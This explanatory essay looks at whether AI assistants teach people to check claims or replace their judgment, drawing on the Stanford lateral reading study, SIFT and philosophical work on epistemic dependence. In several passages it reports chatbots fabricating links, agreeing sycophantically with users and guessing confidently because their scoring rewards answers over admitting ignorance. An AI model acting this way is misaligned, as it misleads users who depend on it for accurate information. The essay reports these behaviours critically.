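# Can AI assistants teach people to verify claims, or do they replace human judgment?

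## How fact-checkers, historians and students judge a website

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. People increasingly use them to check what they read, pasting in a headline, a health tip or a link and asking whether it is true. The assistant usually replies with a verdict (true, false or unproven) and often adds reasons and links.

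People disagree about how using an AI assistant to check claims affects users. Some expect users to learn how to check claims by watching the assistant do it, while others expect them to stop checking and just ask. Arguably, it wouldn't matter much if they stopped, provided the assistant is reliable enough.

Judging between these views requires knowing what good checking involves. Until recently researchers knew little about this, because they had mostly studied ordinary internet users, who turned out to be poor at it. For *Lateral Reading* (2017), Sam Wineburg, a professor of education at Stanford University, and Sarah McGrew, then his doctoral student, looked for people who might be good at it. They watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites while thinking aloud. They later published a peer-reviewed version, *Lateral Reading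 and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), in *Teachers College Record*. Much of today's teaching about online information goes back to this small study.

### Three tasks

The fact-checkers worked for well-regarded news and political fact-checking organisations, most of them in New York or Washington, DC. The historians all held doctorates and taught at colleges or universities in California or Washington state. The students were in their first year at a university that rejected 95 per cent of applicants in 2016. In Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts'*, Wineburg called the participants "the opposite of a random sample" and said the researchers had assumed all three groups would do well.

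Each participant worked through six tasks in about 45 minutes, and the paper reports three in detail. At the start of every task, the researchers reminded participants that they could open new tabs, leave the page and do anything else they normally would, so anyone who stayed on a page chose to. Two coders, including McGrew, graded the participants' conclusions against written scales.

In the first task, participants compared two articles about bullying in schools. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members and publishes the leading journal in its field. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. In its article, the College advises schools against focusing anti-bullying programmes on any particular group of pupils, and implies that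 programmes for gay pupils amount to special treatment. The article looks like a scientific paper, with an abstract, a doctor's name and a list of references.

Every fact-checker judged the Academy the more reliable source. Butler, Sargent and Smith report in *Web Evaluation Skills*, a section of an open textbook, that 50 per cent of the historians and 20 per cent of the students did the same. The other five historians equivocated, and 60 per cent of the students preferred the College. One student judged largely by graphic design, and liked the bullet points and the absence of advertisements.

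Wineburg and McGrew named vertical and lateral reading after directions on a screen. In vertical reading, a person moves up and down a page and judges it from its own content, design and self-description. In lateral reading, a person leaves an unfamiliar page to find out what other sources say about it and its claims, usually in new tabs that line up across the top of the browser. One fact-checker, called Checker C in the paper, spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for the organisation's name. He learned of the split over adoption from its Wikipedia entry. He came back to the article after a minute and twenty seconds, and this time he stopped at the advice that schools should single out no group. He recognised that it probably referred to gay pupils and pupils of colour, and said he would never have known this from the article alone.

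The second task concerned minimumwage.com, a site that argues against raising the minimum wage. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both the site and the Employment Policies Institute, the research body that officially runs it. Participants had five minutes, and those who had not found the institute by then got a hint that somebody else was paying for the site and up to three more minutes to find out who. All ten fact-checkers traced the site to Berman, as did six historians and ten students. On average, the historians took longer to find the institute than the fact-checkers took to find Berman.

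For the third task, participants read a printed news story about nine school students who had sued California over its teacher tenure rules. The case, *Vergara v. California*, had cost more than a million dollars, and participants had five minutes online to find out who paid. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who had founded the campaign group Students Matter.

Here the students were the fastest and the fact-checkers the slowest. Student 17 found Welch's name in 34 seconds on a site that a teachers' union federation had set up to fight the lawsuit, and accepted it without remarking on whose site it was. Checker D took 50 seconds. She spent nearly 20 seconds reading down the page of search results, passed over the union site and three results from Welch's own organisation, and opened three news reports and Wikipedia. Wineburg and McGrew call this practice of scanning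 the results before choosing one "click restraint". She found Welch's name in Wikipedia, then confirmed it by searching for it in a *Washington Post* article. This is corroboration, or testing a claim against independent sources. Both had the right answer, but the scoring rewarded having good grounds for it, which only Checker D had.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bullying:** judged the Academy more reliable | 100% | 50% | 20% |
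| Mean score on the College's page (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Mean time before leaving that page | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| **Minimum wage:** traced the site to Berman | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Mean score before the hint (0–4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Mean time to find the institute | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Mean time to find Berman | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
| **Tenure lawsuit:** found Welch through a reputable source | 90% | at most 70% | 40% |
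| Mean score (0–4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Mean time to an answer | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

The average times make the historians and students look slightly faster than they were. Two historians and nine students never left the College's page, and the averages for finding Berman include only the people who found him. The evidence from the lawsuit task is also weaker than it appears in the paper. Wineburg and McGrew report the same overall test statistic for that task as for the College's page, which is very unlikely to be correct because the groups are much closer together on the lawsuit task. Their direct comparison of fact-checkers with students is more reliable, and it shows a gap that chance alone would produce less than 2% of the time.

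### One website, read vertically and then laterally

Minimumwage.com shows most clearly why the choice of method mattered more than the care people took with it.

A vertical reader begins with the article, "Denmark's Dollar Forty-One Menu", which argues that if the United States copied Denmark's wages, food would cost more and jobs would be scarcer. The article links to the *New York Times* and the *Columbia Journalism Review*. Tabs at the top of the page lead to research reports, news and an interactive map of the American states. One student spent two minutes on the map. A more conscientious reader opens the "About" page and reads that the site is a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a nonprofit that sponsors nonpartisan work by economists at major universities. The institute's own site has a similar description, a founding date of 1991 and an address ending in .org. The reader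 might then assess the methods in the research reports, as one historian set out to do. A sensible person who does all this concludes that a nonpartisan research organisation runs the site, an answer that earned two points out of four.

More patience, attention or intelligence would not have helped a vertical reader, because neither website has any information about Berman and Company.

Checker A looked at the same article for six seconds. She too clicked on "About", but she took only the institute's name from it and opened the institute's site in a second tab. After three seconds on its home page, she went to the institute's description of itself, which she called "profoundly not helpful". A little over half a minute into the task, she opened another tab and searched for the institute by name. She read the snippets, the short extracts that Google shows under each result, skipped the first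 four results and chose SourceWatch, a reference site. Its entry described the institute as one of several front groups that a PR firm had created, and quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the institute's address and seen no sign of an office. At one minute and 27 seconds, she followed the footnote for that quotation to a National Public Radio story. Instead of reading the whole story, she searched it for the institute's name, found the passage and confirmed the account. She had her answer just over two minutes in, and only then went back to minimumwage.com.

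The radio story was SourceWatch's own source, so she had confirmed that the reporter gave this account but had not found independent support for it. That is probably enough for a two-minute check of who is behind a website. On average, the fact-checkers visited six sites before making up their minds.

She was fast because she knew what to ignore. She barely read the article whose publisher she was investigating, and she didn't need to form an opinion on Danish wages.

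### Why the historians struggled

Historians judge sources for a living, and earlier research had shown that they do it well by asking who wrote a document, when and for what purpose. Most of them still work with paper in archives, where somebody has usually recorded where the documents came from before the historian sees them, and where an impressive letterhead took some effort to fake. On the web, anyone can put together a logo, a motto and a list of references in an afternoon. The historians still asked who was behind a website, but many of them relied on the site's own description of itself for the answer.

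The references misled the historians most. Seven of the ten historians commented on the list at the end of the College's article, and several treated it as a reason to trust the article. Six of the ten entries cited refereed journals, but the others were two Yahoo News blog posts, an online dictionary and the Alliance Defense Fund. One historian, who never left the page, thought the article was reliable because an expert had written it, had cited experts and had presumably had colleagues review it, though she had verified none of this. Wineburg and McGrew connect such judgments with the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. People who use it estimate how likely something is to belong to a category by how closely it resembles their picture of that category, and the College's page resembled a medical page.

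Some historians tried to look elsewhere but failed because they lacked technique. Historian K wanted to know who ran minimumwage.com and typed the address into the search bar with a space after "minimum". She got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She then added the word "conservative" and a question mark, which didn't help either, and went back to the site to examine its research.

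Historian N failed to find out who had paid for the tenure lawsuit because he followed his professional instinct to consult the original source. On Wikipedia, he skipped the article and went to the original court filing in its references, which he read for nearly three minutes. A scholar writing a history of the case would have been right to start there, but the filing does not mention Welch, who funded the lawsuit.

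Two of the ten historians worked much as the fact-checkers did. In *Internet or Archive?*, a companion study, McGrew gave the same kinds of participants a contentious historical claim and identified successful approaches among historians as well as fact-checkers. The historians' expertise was therefore real, but tied to a kind of material. Schools may share some of the blame for the students' results. In an interview with Education Week (2021), Wineburg pointed out that pupils learn to read a text thoroughly before they judge it, and argued that on the web this wastes time on pages that do not deserve it.

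### Objections and limits

The American College of Pediatricians, one of the organisations in the test, objected to it. Its *Commentary on a Stanford University Study* (2023, first issued in November 2017) argues that the fact-checkers were only "opinion checkers" who ignored the article and its evidence and collected hostile remarks about its publisher from Wikipedia and from advocacy groups such as the Southern Poverty Law Center. The College says that the people who read the text did the real checking, and that they rated the College well.

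The College is an interested party, and its account of the historians and students does not match what they said aloud. They noticed that the article had references and which journals they came from. They did not open the studies and check the article against them, and a reader with no training in paediatrics could hardly have done so in ten minutes. Looking up the College could reveal facts directly relevant to how it uses evidence that its reference list would not show. Francis Collins, who had directed the US National Institutes of Health, had complained in public that the College took language from his book out of context to support an ideology.

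The complaint is still partly right. Lateral reading helps a person judge whether to trust a source, not whether a particular claim is true, and a disreputable group can be right. It also relies on other people's reputations. A lateral reader who believes what SourceWatch or the *Washington Post* reports is deferring, that is, believing something because a reliable source says so, without checking the grounds. So the contrast between a person who checks and a person who asks a machine is less sharp than it first appears. The fact-checkers also asked others, but they chose whom to ask and usually asked more than one source.

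The College also accused the researchers of bias. The researchers' view of the two organisations did affect the scoring in the bullying task, because anyone who rated the two as equally trustworthy got no points. The other tasks are much less open to this charge, because who created minimumwage.com and who paid for a lawsuit are questions of fact. The fact-checkers did best on those tasks as well.

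The size and make-up of the sample are a bigger worry. With ten people in a group, two or three unusual individuals can move the average a long way, and Wineburg and McGrew concede that a sample two or three times as large might have produced different results. They stood by while participants worked and warned them when a minute remained. They also chose sites whose appearance hides something important. A vertical reader would often reach the right conclusion on an ordinary honest page, so the results don't show how often vertical reading misleads people in daily life. The fact-checkers all passed the one clear test of whether they also trust what deserves trust, but that test was a single page, the Academy's article.

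The fact-checkers also drew on what they already knew. They could place the *Daily Kos* on the left and the *Daily Caller* on the right. They knew that nonprofit status proves little about an organisation's motives, and that companies pay specialists to push pages up the search results. Checker A skipped four results and picked a fifth because she could tell from a few words which was worth opening. A novice who imitates her by leaving the page may land on something worse. A comparison of experts with non-experts cannot separate the effect of the procedure from that of the knowledge, or show that people who learn the procedure would close the gap. That requires experiments that teach the procedure, and researchers have since run several.

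### SIFT

Many students now encounter a version of the procedure developed by Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist who has since built AI tools for checking claims. In *SIFT (The Four Moves)*, Caulfield (2019) lists four steps for evaluating a source: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context.

Stopping means asking, before reading or sharing, whether one knows the website and its reputation. It also means pausing later if a search has drifted from its purpose. Investigating the source means spending about a minute finding out who is speaking and what they want. Caulfield gives the example of a video on the benefits of milk. The dairy industry may be right about milk, but a viewer should know who made the film. Finding better coverage means leaving the original page and looking for the best available reporting on the claim. If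 a Save the Koalas Foundation announces that koalas are extinct, checking what several good sources report about koalas may be quicker than investigating the foundation. Tracing means following a quotation, clip or research finding back to where it first appeared, to see what somebody cut or changed.

All four moves have counterparts in the Stanford recordings. Checker C stopped after eight seconds and investigated the College. Checker D ignored both sides' websites in the tenure case and looked for press reports. Checker A traced a quotation to the broadcast it came from. Caulfield writes on his blog, Hapgood, that lateral reading is a principle underlying at least two of the moves and perhaps three.

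He offered SIFT as a replacement for checklists, especially the CRAAP test, which asks students to rate a page for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Wineburg and McGrew had criticized such checklists for drawing attention to the features easiest to fake. The Employment Policies Institute, for example, had an .org address and charitable status, and would have done well on many of these checklists. The project page *SIFT* reports that hundreds of North American research libraries teach the method, and calls it one of the two main ways American universities teach information literacy.

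Caulfield also partly addresses the worry about "opinion checkers" by matching the depth of a check to its purpose. Someone who only wants to repost an article can stop once they know the publication is reputable, while someone doing serious research may need to verify individual claims. SIFT's four moves cannot supply the fact-checkers' knowledge of which sources are good, or the search technique that Historian K lacked. Wineburg himself told Education Week that lateral reading "isn't a cure-all".

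### Four outcomes to keep apart

Suppose a reader asks an AI assistant about minimumwage.com and learns, correctly, that a public relations firm is behind it. If she can answer a question about the site correctly while the assistant is open, she has accuracy with help. If she still knows who runs it a month later, she has a corrected belief that lasts. If she can find out without an assistant who pays for a different institute with an equally bland name, she has unaided skill on new claims. If she looks this up when nobody has asked her to, she has a verification habit.

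People can know the truth about a website, have the skill to check one, or be inclined to check without having all three. A reader may remember the truth about one website for years and still not know how to check the next. Historian K was somewhat inclined to look elsewhere but lacked the skill. Many people presumably have the skill but seldom use it.

Psychologists and education researchers drew similar distinctions long before chatbots. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson's *Partners in Cognition* separated effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works with it, from effects *of* it, which remain when the person works alone. Soderstrom and Bjork's *Learning versus performance* (2015), a review of research on memory and motor skills, concludes that performance during training is often an unreliable guide to lasting learning, because people can improve while learning little and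 can learn without visibly improving. A rise in accuracy while someone uses an assistant is therefore weak evidence about what they can do later. The direct way to find out is an unaided retest, given later without the assistant.

Such a test needs new claims, since a user might remember the old answers. It measures transfer, the application of a learned procedure to claims the user hasn't practiced on. Pan and Bjork (2020) distinguish transfer from retention, which is keeping knowledge and skill over weeks, months or years. A good test of an assistant's effect on users would measure both transfer and retention.

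The Stanford study measured unaided skill, with only the open web for help. It did not measure habit, because the researchers picked the sites and asked people to judge them. Habit may well be the hardest of the four to produce. Wineburg and McGrew cite Microsoft researchers who found that on 80 per cent of some 200,000 web pages, visitors stayed no longer than 70 seconds. Even the fact-checkers, who were fast, needed almost three and a half minutes to work out what was behind minimumwage.com.

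An assistant could in principle serve as a scaffold, which in education research means temporary support that lets a learner do something they can't yet do alone. The term comes from a 1976 study of tutors who helped young children build a wooden pyramid. In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, Pea (2004) argues that scaffolding must include fading, the gradual removal of support as the learner takes over. If the support never fades, he writes, the person and tool form a system of "distributed intelligence", which should not be called scaffolded learning. He does not mean this as a criticism, since many worthwhile activities are impossible without computers and he thinks fading is out of the question for them. A permanent assistant may still lead its users to accurate judgments and true beliefs, but only taking it away would show whether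 they had learned to check claims themselves.

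## The case for assistants as teachers of checking, and the case against

Mike Caulfield and Sam Wineburg co-wrote *Verified* (2023), a guide to checking online information. Caulfield recounts in *SIFT for AI* that they had sent the publisher the final pages a week before ChatGPT came out, and begged for six more to deal with it. They have since stressed different things. Caulfield teaches students to investigate claims with an assistant, and expects that with practice they will learn to do it on their own. Wineburg, who writes about AI with Nadav Ziv, worries that chatbots set a poor example of thinking, and wants students to learn to search the web first. Both sides argue mainly from long teaching experience, because they have little data on how assistants affect their users.

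### A map of the evidence

Caulfield told Stefanie Panke in the interview *AI is less like programming and more like spreadsheets* that he tried his usual test questions on ChatGPT when it appeared and decided it was junk. He changed his mind when companies connected their models to web search. By then he had taught searching for more than a decade and had seen that few people master it. In *Deep Background*, an October 2025 episode of the podcast Teaching in Higher Ed, he says many people freeze at the search box because they cannot turn what they have read into keywords. With an assistant, they can paste in the whole claim.

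Caulfield's main argument is that beginners don't know what to ask. A student who reads that a study found chocolate improves memory cannot list the half-dozen questions an expert would ask about the study, because learning what to ask takes years. Once she has the questions, though, she can look into them, compare the answers and decide which matter. Caulfield therefore wants the assistant to produce what he calls a preliminary map of the evidence, which the student then uses to explore.

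This fits a conclusion Caulfield had already reached from teaching SIFT, his four-step method for checking sources. He argues that much of what teachers take for poor thinking is thinking with too little information. He recalls comparing students' answers from before and after a course. One student's later answer sounded so much like a graduate seminar that he assumed he had scrambled the spreadsheet. The students had formed a habit of looking things up before they started to reason, without using AI. Some students gained little from SIFT, and Caulfield found that this was linked more to weak reading comprehension than to their beliefs. An assistant that replies with long tables may well be of little help to the same students.

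His most elaborate attempt to produce such maps is Deep Background, a free set of instructions of about 3,000 words that a user pastes into a chatbot. He published an earlier version in full in *SIFT Toolbox for Claude Released*. Under these instructions, the model breaks the user's text into factual claims and researches each one. It lists the claims that hold up in one table and the errors in another, with corrections and a credibility rating from one to five. It then rates the sources, writes a corrected summary, gives a verdict and adds a research tip.

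The model must also label the evidence by type, because each type needs a different check. A photograph has to be real and unaltered, a witness has to have been there, and an expert's expertise has to be relevant. Caulfield borrows a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who separated a claim from the evidence for it and from the assumption, often unstated, that links the two. A post might cite a true statistic that supports its conclusion only under a doubtful assumption. Caulfield thinks most misinformation works this way, by offering a fact as evidence for something it cannot show.

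After the first answer, the user can type "another round". In the earlier version, the model then looks for one source that contradicts the majority view, one that supports it and one that gives a different answer. Caulfield noticed that when a later round revealed problems with an earlier one, he absorbed the result perhaps better than if the first answer had been perfect. He had followed an investigation as it changed direction, and he wants students to have that experience too.

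Caulfield later removed a section on what a fact-checker might say, because people fixated on that verdict. On his project page, he describes Deep Background as a "contextualization prompt" that leaves the conclusions to the researcher.

Before releasing the earlier version of his prompts, Caulfield tried it on almost 1,000 items and checked every line of the output for about 150 of them. With Google's Gemini 2.5, he found that the links were sound until about the tenth, after which the model began to make them up. A student who clicked on only the first three would have missed the problem. These tests examined the model's answers and did not measure what students learn from them.

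### Three moves, and an exercise on chocolate

Caulfield realized that most people would not pay for the best models or paste in thousands of words before asking a question. *Critical Thinking in the Age of AI*, Simmons University's report on a talk he gave there in November 2025, describes the shorter routine he now teaches: "get it in, track it down, follow up". He designed it for free tools such as AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine.

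The first step, "get it in", is to paste the claim into the assistant with no comment, or with a dry request to analyse it. In a note on the routine accompanying videos such as *Critical Thinking with AI Mode #44*, Caulfield explains that this makes the step easy and guards against sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user. A request for proof that a story is false, for example, shows which answer the user wants.

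To "track it down", the user opens the links and checks whether the sources support what the assistant reported. Caulfield compares the assistant to the drones in science fiction films that fly ahead and map a cave that the crew still has to enter.

To "follow up", the user asks a second question, ideally about the evidence for and against the claim. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, Caulfield reports more than a thousand tests of AI Mode, which he graded with a scoring program he built. Almost any neutral second question improved the answer on average, and questions about evidence were the most useful for his purposes. The programmer Simon Willison highlighted one example in *Simon Willison's Weblog* (2025). AI Mode was usually right about a misleading photograph, supposedly of a woman named Shirley Slade, but was occasionally wrong. When Caulfield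 asked for the evidence on both sides, the response began without taking a position and concluded that the picture was a fake.

Caulfield works through a longer example about bowling. A social media post blamed Bowlero, a company that buys up bowling alleys, for the decline of bowling leagues, and linked this to *Bowling Alone*, Robert Putnam's book on the loss of community life in America. Caulfield pasted in the text, and the first answer largely repeated the post's argument. He then asked for the evidence for and against Bowlero being bad for leagues. The answer gave a case for each side, including a claim that one busy Saturday of casual bowling brings in about $60,000, compared with roughly $50,000 a year from a 36-week league. When he skipped the first step and asked only about the evidence, the answer left out the connection to Putnam and read more like advice on where to go bowling.

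Many of the links in the longer answer led to Reddit. Caulfield would trace the $60,000 figure before sharing it, but he tells readers who are just curious that they can stop at the second answer. By then, he says, they have done more than nearly everyone else. This is sensible advice for building a habit, since people are more likely to repeat something short, but a user can follow it without ever leaving the chatbot.

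He asks for more in class. In an exercise he led at Simmons and Trinity that November, the class starts with a study that many readers would take to show that eating chocolate helps them remember things, and considers whether it does show that.

Everyone opens a link to a ready-made first answer in AI Mode, but Caulfield tells them not to read it, only to use it to find the study. This often takes two clicks, because the assistant tends to link to a news story about the research, which links to the paper. They then answer some simple questions about the paper. It is recent and was published in a journal. Its highlights mention flavanols, a group of compounds in cocoa, but not chocolate.

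The participants then return to AI Mode and use a prompt template to ask the model to evaluate the evidence for a claim, match the evidence with rebuttals in a table and rate its strength. They have to fill in the claim themselves. One person might ask whether this study shows that chocolate increases recall, while another might ask the much broader question of whether eating chocolate improves memory. Caulfield considers choosing the wording part of the lesson, because students find it hard to state exactly what they are testing.

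Next they compare their tables and pick out what they find convincing or odd. According to one row in Caulfield's own table, the bitter taste of the flavanols might cause some of the effect. A group could then check whether that summary is correct and whether sugar would cancel the benefit. Another row described a long-term study of older adults that did find an effect, but the participants had taken supplements rather than eaten chocolate. The groups also discuss how much weight to give research on mice compared with brain scans. At Simmons, they finished by finding out who had paid for the study. In an exchange with readers, Caulfield reports that when he asked whether the chocolate industry had funded the study, the model found the paper's conflict-of-interest statement and answered no.

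The students do a fair amount of work in this exercise. They formulate the claim, open the paper and choose which rows to doubt. The assistant does the hardest parts, finding the other studies and rating their strength. Caulfield admits that students discussing those ratings do not fully know what they are talking about, but he expects them to pick up a rough sense of research methods, with a good teacher steering the discussion. That is plausible, but the praise he quotes came from faculty members at his workshops, who had presumably read many studies already.

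### Apprentices and their masters

Cognitive apprenticeship, which Allan Collins, John Seely Brown and Susan Newman set out in 1989, is the theory of learning that best supports Caulfield. An apprentice tailor watches the master cut cloth, tries it under supervision and gradually takes over. Reading and reasoning are harder to learn this way because an expert does most of the work silently. Collins and his colleagues wanted teachers to make that work visible by thinking aloud. The teacher then coaches students as they try the task, helps with the parts they cannot yet manage and withdraws the help as they improve. Students also explain their own reasoning and compare it with the expert's.

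One of their main examples was reciprocal teaching, Annemarie Palincsar and Ann Brown's method for weak readers. A teacher and a few pupils take turns leading a discussion of a passage. The leader asks a question about it, sums it up, clears up difficulties and predicts what will come next. The teacher demonstrates and prompts a lot at first, then says less as the pupils get better at leading.

Caulfield thinks assistants could make this sort of demonstration available on demand. A sociologist's published paper usually leaves out how she reached her conclusions, so until recently a student had to be in the room to see a sociologist think. Now the student can ask an assistant how a sociologist would approach a question. Caulfield tried something similar when he asked AI Mode to read a scene from the 1927 film *Wings* as a historian would. People often call the scene the first gay kiss in mainstream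 cinema. The answer covered the freedom that films gave characters to show emotion at a deathbed, the closeness of soldiers in the First World War and the exaggerated acting of silent cinema. Students could research each of these ideas and decide how far it changed their view of the scene.

The chocolate exercise fits the theory less well. An apprentice fact-checker would learn a lot from watching Checker D, in the Stanford study, choose among her search results. A table of evidence doesn't show which searches the model tried or which results it ignored, so it is another finished product, much like the sociologist's paper.

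Withdrawing the help is a bigger problem. Caulfield told the podcast that using an assistant can be scaffolding or cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool, depending on how people structure the interaction. He said the scaffolding "hopefully" comes down over time, but the three moves include no step for removing it. A student can paste in the same request for evidence the hundredth time as the first. A teacher could change this by having students write their own questions about a study before they see the assistant's, and by leaving the assistant out towards the end of term. Some developers try to limit the help by building assistants that ask questions instead of answering them. Someone checking a health tip at home on an ordinary chatbot has neither a teacher nor software designed this way.

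Caulfield could also reply that people will rarely need to check claims without AI. In *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)*, a 2026 draft, he predicts that within about two years people will come across most links through AI. He also thinks that the person who passes on a claim is now seldom worth investigating. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, he led a team that studied how people got news of it on Twitter. Over three days, relevant posts from the six most followed news organisations drew 112 million views. Posts from the top seven accounts that existed only on Twitter, almost all of which gave no sources, drew 1.6 billion. He writes that looking into the people behind such accounts is like questioning the mailman about a flyer he has delivered.

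Caulfield's draft therefore changes the order of SIFT. In the original method, students investigated the source of a claim before looking for other coverage. In the new version, they put the claim into an assistant, ask about the evidence, ask for better sources and then check those sources outside the assistant. Caulfield has not tested the new version and says he lacks the resources to do so. The new version builds partly on work that Google paid for, though he denies that the money influenced him.

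A science educator who read the draft warned that the change might take away an easier starting point. Scientific evidence is often too hard for students to follow, but they could check the source even when they didn't understand the data. Caulfield agreed that lessons on sources had been his easiest and had built confidence, but replied that students could take the steps after the first in any order. That only partly answers the objection. Checker A could investigate minimumwage.com without forming an opinion on Danish wages, but a beginner who starts with the evidence has to weigh mouse studies against brain scans, and will probably need the assistant's help for longer.

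### The example a chatbot sets

Wineburg and Ziv also start from how little beginners know, and conclude that beginners are poorly equipped to use a chatbot. In *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?* (2024), they disagree with Hal Abelson, an MIT professor who tells students to be wary of anything that "sounds fishy". They reply that students are the people least able to notice. Their example is a chatbot's account of the Battle of Lexington, which opened the American Revolution. In it, an unknown British soldier fired first and two or three British soldiers died. In fact, nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldier died. Neither error would sound fishy to someone who has not studied the battle.

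Assistants have improved a great deal since 2024, but the argument does not depend on how often they are wrong, because a beginner usually cannot detect an error by reading the answer. Several American states warn students to evaluate AI answers critically. Wineburg and Ziv compare this to telling learner drivers to be cautious without teaching them to signal or check their blind spots. The two want schools to explain how chatbots can mislead, and to teach students to leave the chatbot and search the web, as fact-checkers do when they come across an unfamiliar website.

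They also suggest comparing a chatbot's answer with the Wikipedia entry on the same subject. Wikipedia requires sources for its claims, and each entry has a Talk page where editors argue about the evidence. Wikipedia is a good choice because a student who reads a Talk page sees people raising doubts and answering them, which is closer to what Collins and his colleagues had in mind than a table of results.

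In their later essay, *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words* (2025), Wineburg and Ziv discuss the example chatbots set by avoiding the words "I don't know". They cite research from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on why chatbots make things up. A model that admits ignorance gets the same score as one that answers wrongly, so guessing can't lower its score. Historians and fact-checkers, by contrast, look into where something comes from before they rely on it. A student who learns from a chatbot may conclude that a good answer is complete and confident. Wineburg and Ziv think teachers should ask whether they can use the tool in a way that models the thinking they want to teach.

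This objection applies to chatbots as companies have trained them and may not hold for all assistants, since developers could change how they score models. Users can also ask for evidence on both sides, which often brings out doubts and disagreements that the first answer left out. But they have to know to ask, and Caulfield himself sees students type in one question and take the response as the answer.

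Wineburg and Ziv offer one piece of direct evidence from a pilot study by the Digital Inquiry Group, the successor to Wineburg's research group at Stanford. Students in the study used AI to search the internet, and the researchers asked them to evaluate a ChatGPT answer that cited no sources. "It touches on everything you could think of to ask," one student said, and another wrote that the answer was detailed. These remarks recall the undergraduate who preferred the College of Pediatricians' page partly for its bullet points. The students had good reason to distrust the answer, because without sources it gave a lateral reader no author or publisher to look up.

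The essay quotes only these two students and does not report how many took part, how the researchers chose them or how many noticed that the sources were missing. Wineburg and Ziv are suitably cautious, writing that students "may" be judging AI as they judge websites and that the chatbot's confident tone is a likely cause. But both quoted students praised the detail, and neither mentioned the tone. The pilot shows that some students judge a chatbot's answer by how thorough it looks, but not how common this is or whether using a chatbot makes them worse at judging other things. In *Think Your Students Know More About AI Than You Do?*, published in October 2026, the pair were still urging teachers not to overestimate what students understand about AI.

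### Answering for a belief

The philosopher Catherine Elgin gives a reason for concern that would hold even if chatbots were accurate and modest. In *Epistemic Agency* (2013), she adapts Immanuel Kant's idea that moral agents make the laws that bind them. She argues that responsible thinkers do the same with standards of reasoning. They decide together what counts as a good reason, and each answers to the others for their beliefs. So students need to learn the methods of a subject and also see themselves as responsible for giving reasons that their peers can respect.

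Elgin's argument applies to chatbots, though she was not writing about them. Suppose a student repeats an assistant's correct verdict that a website is a front for a lobbying firm. When a classmate asks how she knows, she can only say that the assistant told her. Even if the assistant gave her reasons, only she could accept them as good enough and stand behind them.

This can't mean that she has to check everything herself, because then nobody could responsibly believe much. Checker A relied on SourceWatch and a radio report, and could have explained why she trusted them. A student might defend her reliance on an assistant in the same way if she knew how well it did on similar questions and which sources it had used. Elgin's argument therefore counts against thoughtless deference more than against deference itself. Caulfield similarly tells students to stay "above" the AI process and not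 "in" it. A philosophical argument can't settle whether people who use assistants every day will keep that distance.

### Where they agree and where they part

The two sides agree more than their emphasis suggests. Wineburg and Ziv call AI a potentially powerful "contextualization portal", and Caulfield describes it as "a portal, not a portrait". Both compare its answers to a smoothie whose ingredients nobody can identify. Wineburg and Ziv approvingly cite Caulfield's advice to ask for the evidence for and against a claim. Their group is also experimenting with lessons on getting chatbots to cite sources and to favour expert ones over Reddit threads. Both sides want students to treat a chatbot session as a process and to check anything important outside the chatbot.

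They differ over how soon students should start and how much the assistant should do. Wineburg and Ziv compare much current teaching about AI to putting someone without a licence in a Formula 1 car. Part of this is a difference in temperament, but part of it turns on questions that experiments could answer:

- **Can beginners steer an assistant?** In *The End(s) of Argument* (2025), his newsletter, Caulfield maintains that users can improve an assistant's answer through follow-up questions without already knowing the right one. A request for evidence on both sides does work without any suspicion that something is wrong. But he also found that "Are you sure?" is a bad follow-up, and it is probably the one that most beginners would think of.
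- **Do students open the sources?** Caulfield's routine depends on it, and in his workshops he makes sure that it happens. On their own, students might stop at the second answer.
- **Does a table of evidence make people more critical, or just more impressed?** Caulfield expects the rebuttals to start an argument. The students in the pilot praised an answer for its detail, and a table with ratings looks more thorough still.
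- **Does it help to learn searching first?** Wineburg and Ziv think that students need search skills to use AI responsibly. If Caulfield is right about where people will find their links, some of that time might be better spent on questioning an assistant.
- **Can students eventually draw the map themselves?** After a term of exercises like the one on chocolate, a class could get a new study and no assistant. If Caulfield is right, they should raise better questions about it than students who spent the term on something else, and perhaps as good as those of students who learned to search.

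## The case for relying on a good automated checker

Caulfield and Wineburg both want people to be able to check claims themselves. A third view questions that goal. It holds that people should believe what is true and not believe what is false, and that asking a reliable checker is a reasonable way to do both. A reader who asks a good assistant can learn within seconds who is behind minimumwage.com, which most of the Stanford students never found out. If the assistant does just as well on other websites, it is hard to say what she loses by never learning to check them herself.

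The philosophical arguments for this view are older than today's chatbots and mostly concern human experts.

### When thinking for oneself is irrational

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

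Hardwig explains why such beliefs can still be rational by describing an expert who has good reasons to believe something and a layperson who lacks those reasons. He argues that if the layperson has good reasons to think that the expert has them, her belief is rational too. This holds even if she could not do the research, judge its quality or follow an explanation of it. Otherwise, he points out, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

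His main example is a particle physics experiment whose three-and-a-half-page report had 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then divided up the analysis. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. If physicists have to take one another's word within their own experiment, other people can hardly avoid doing the same.

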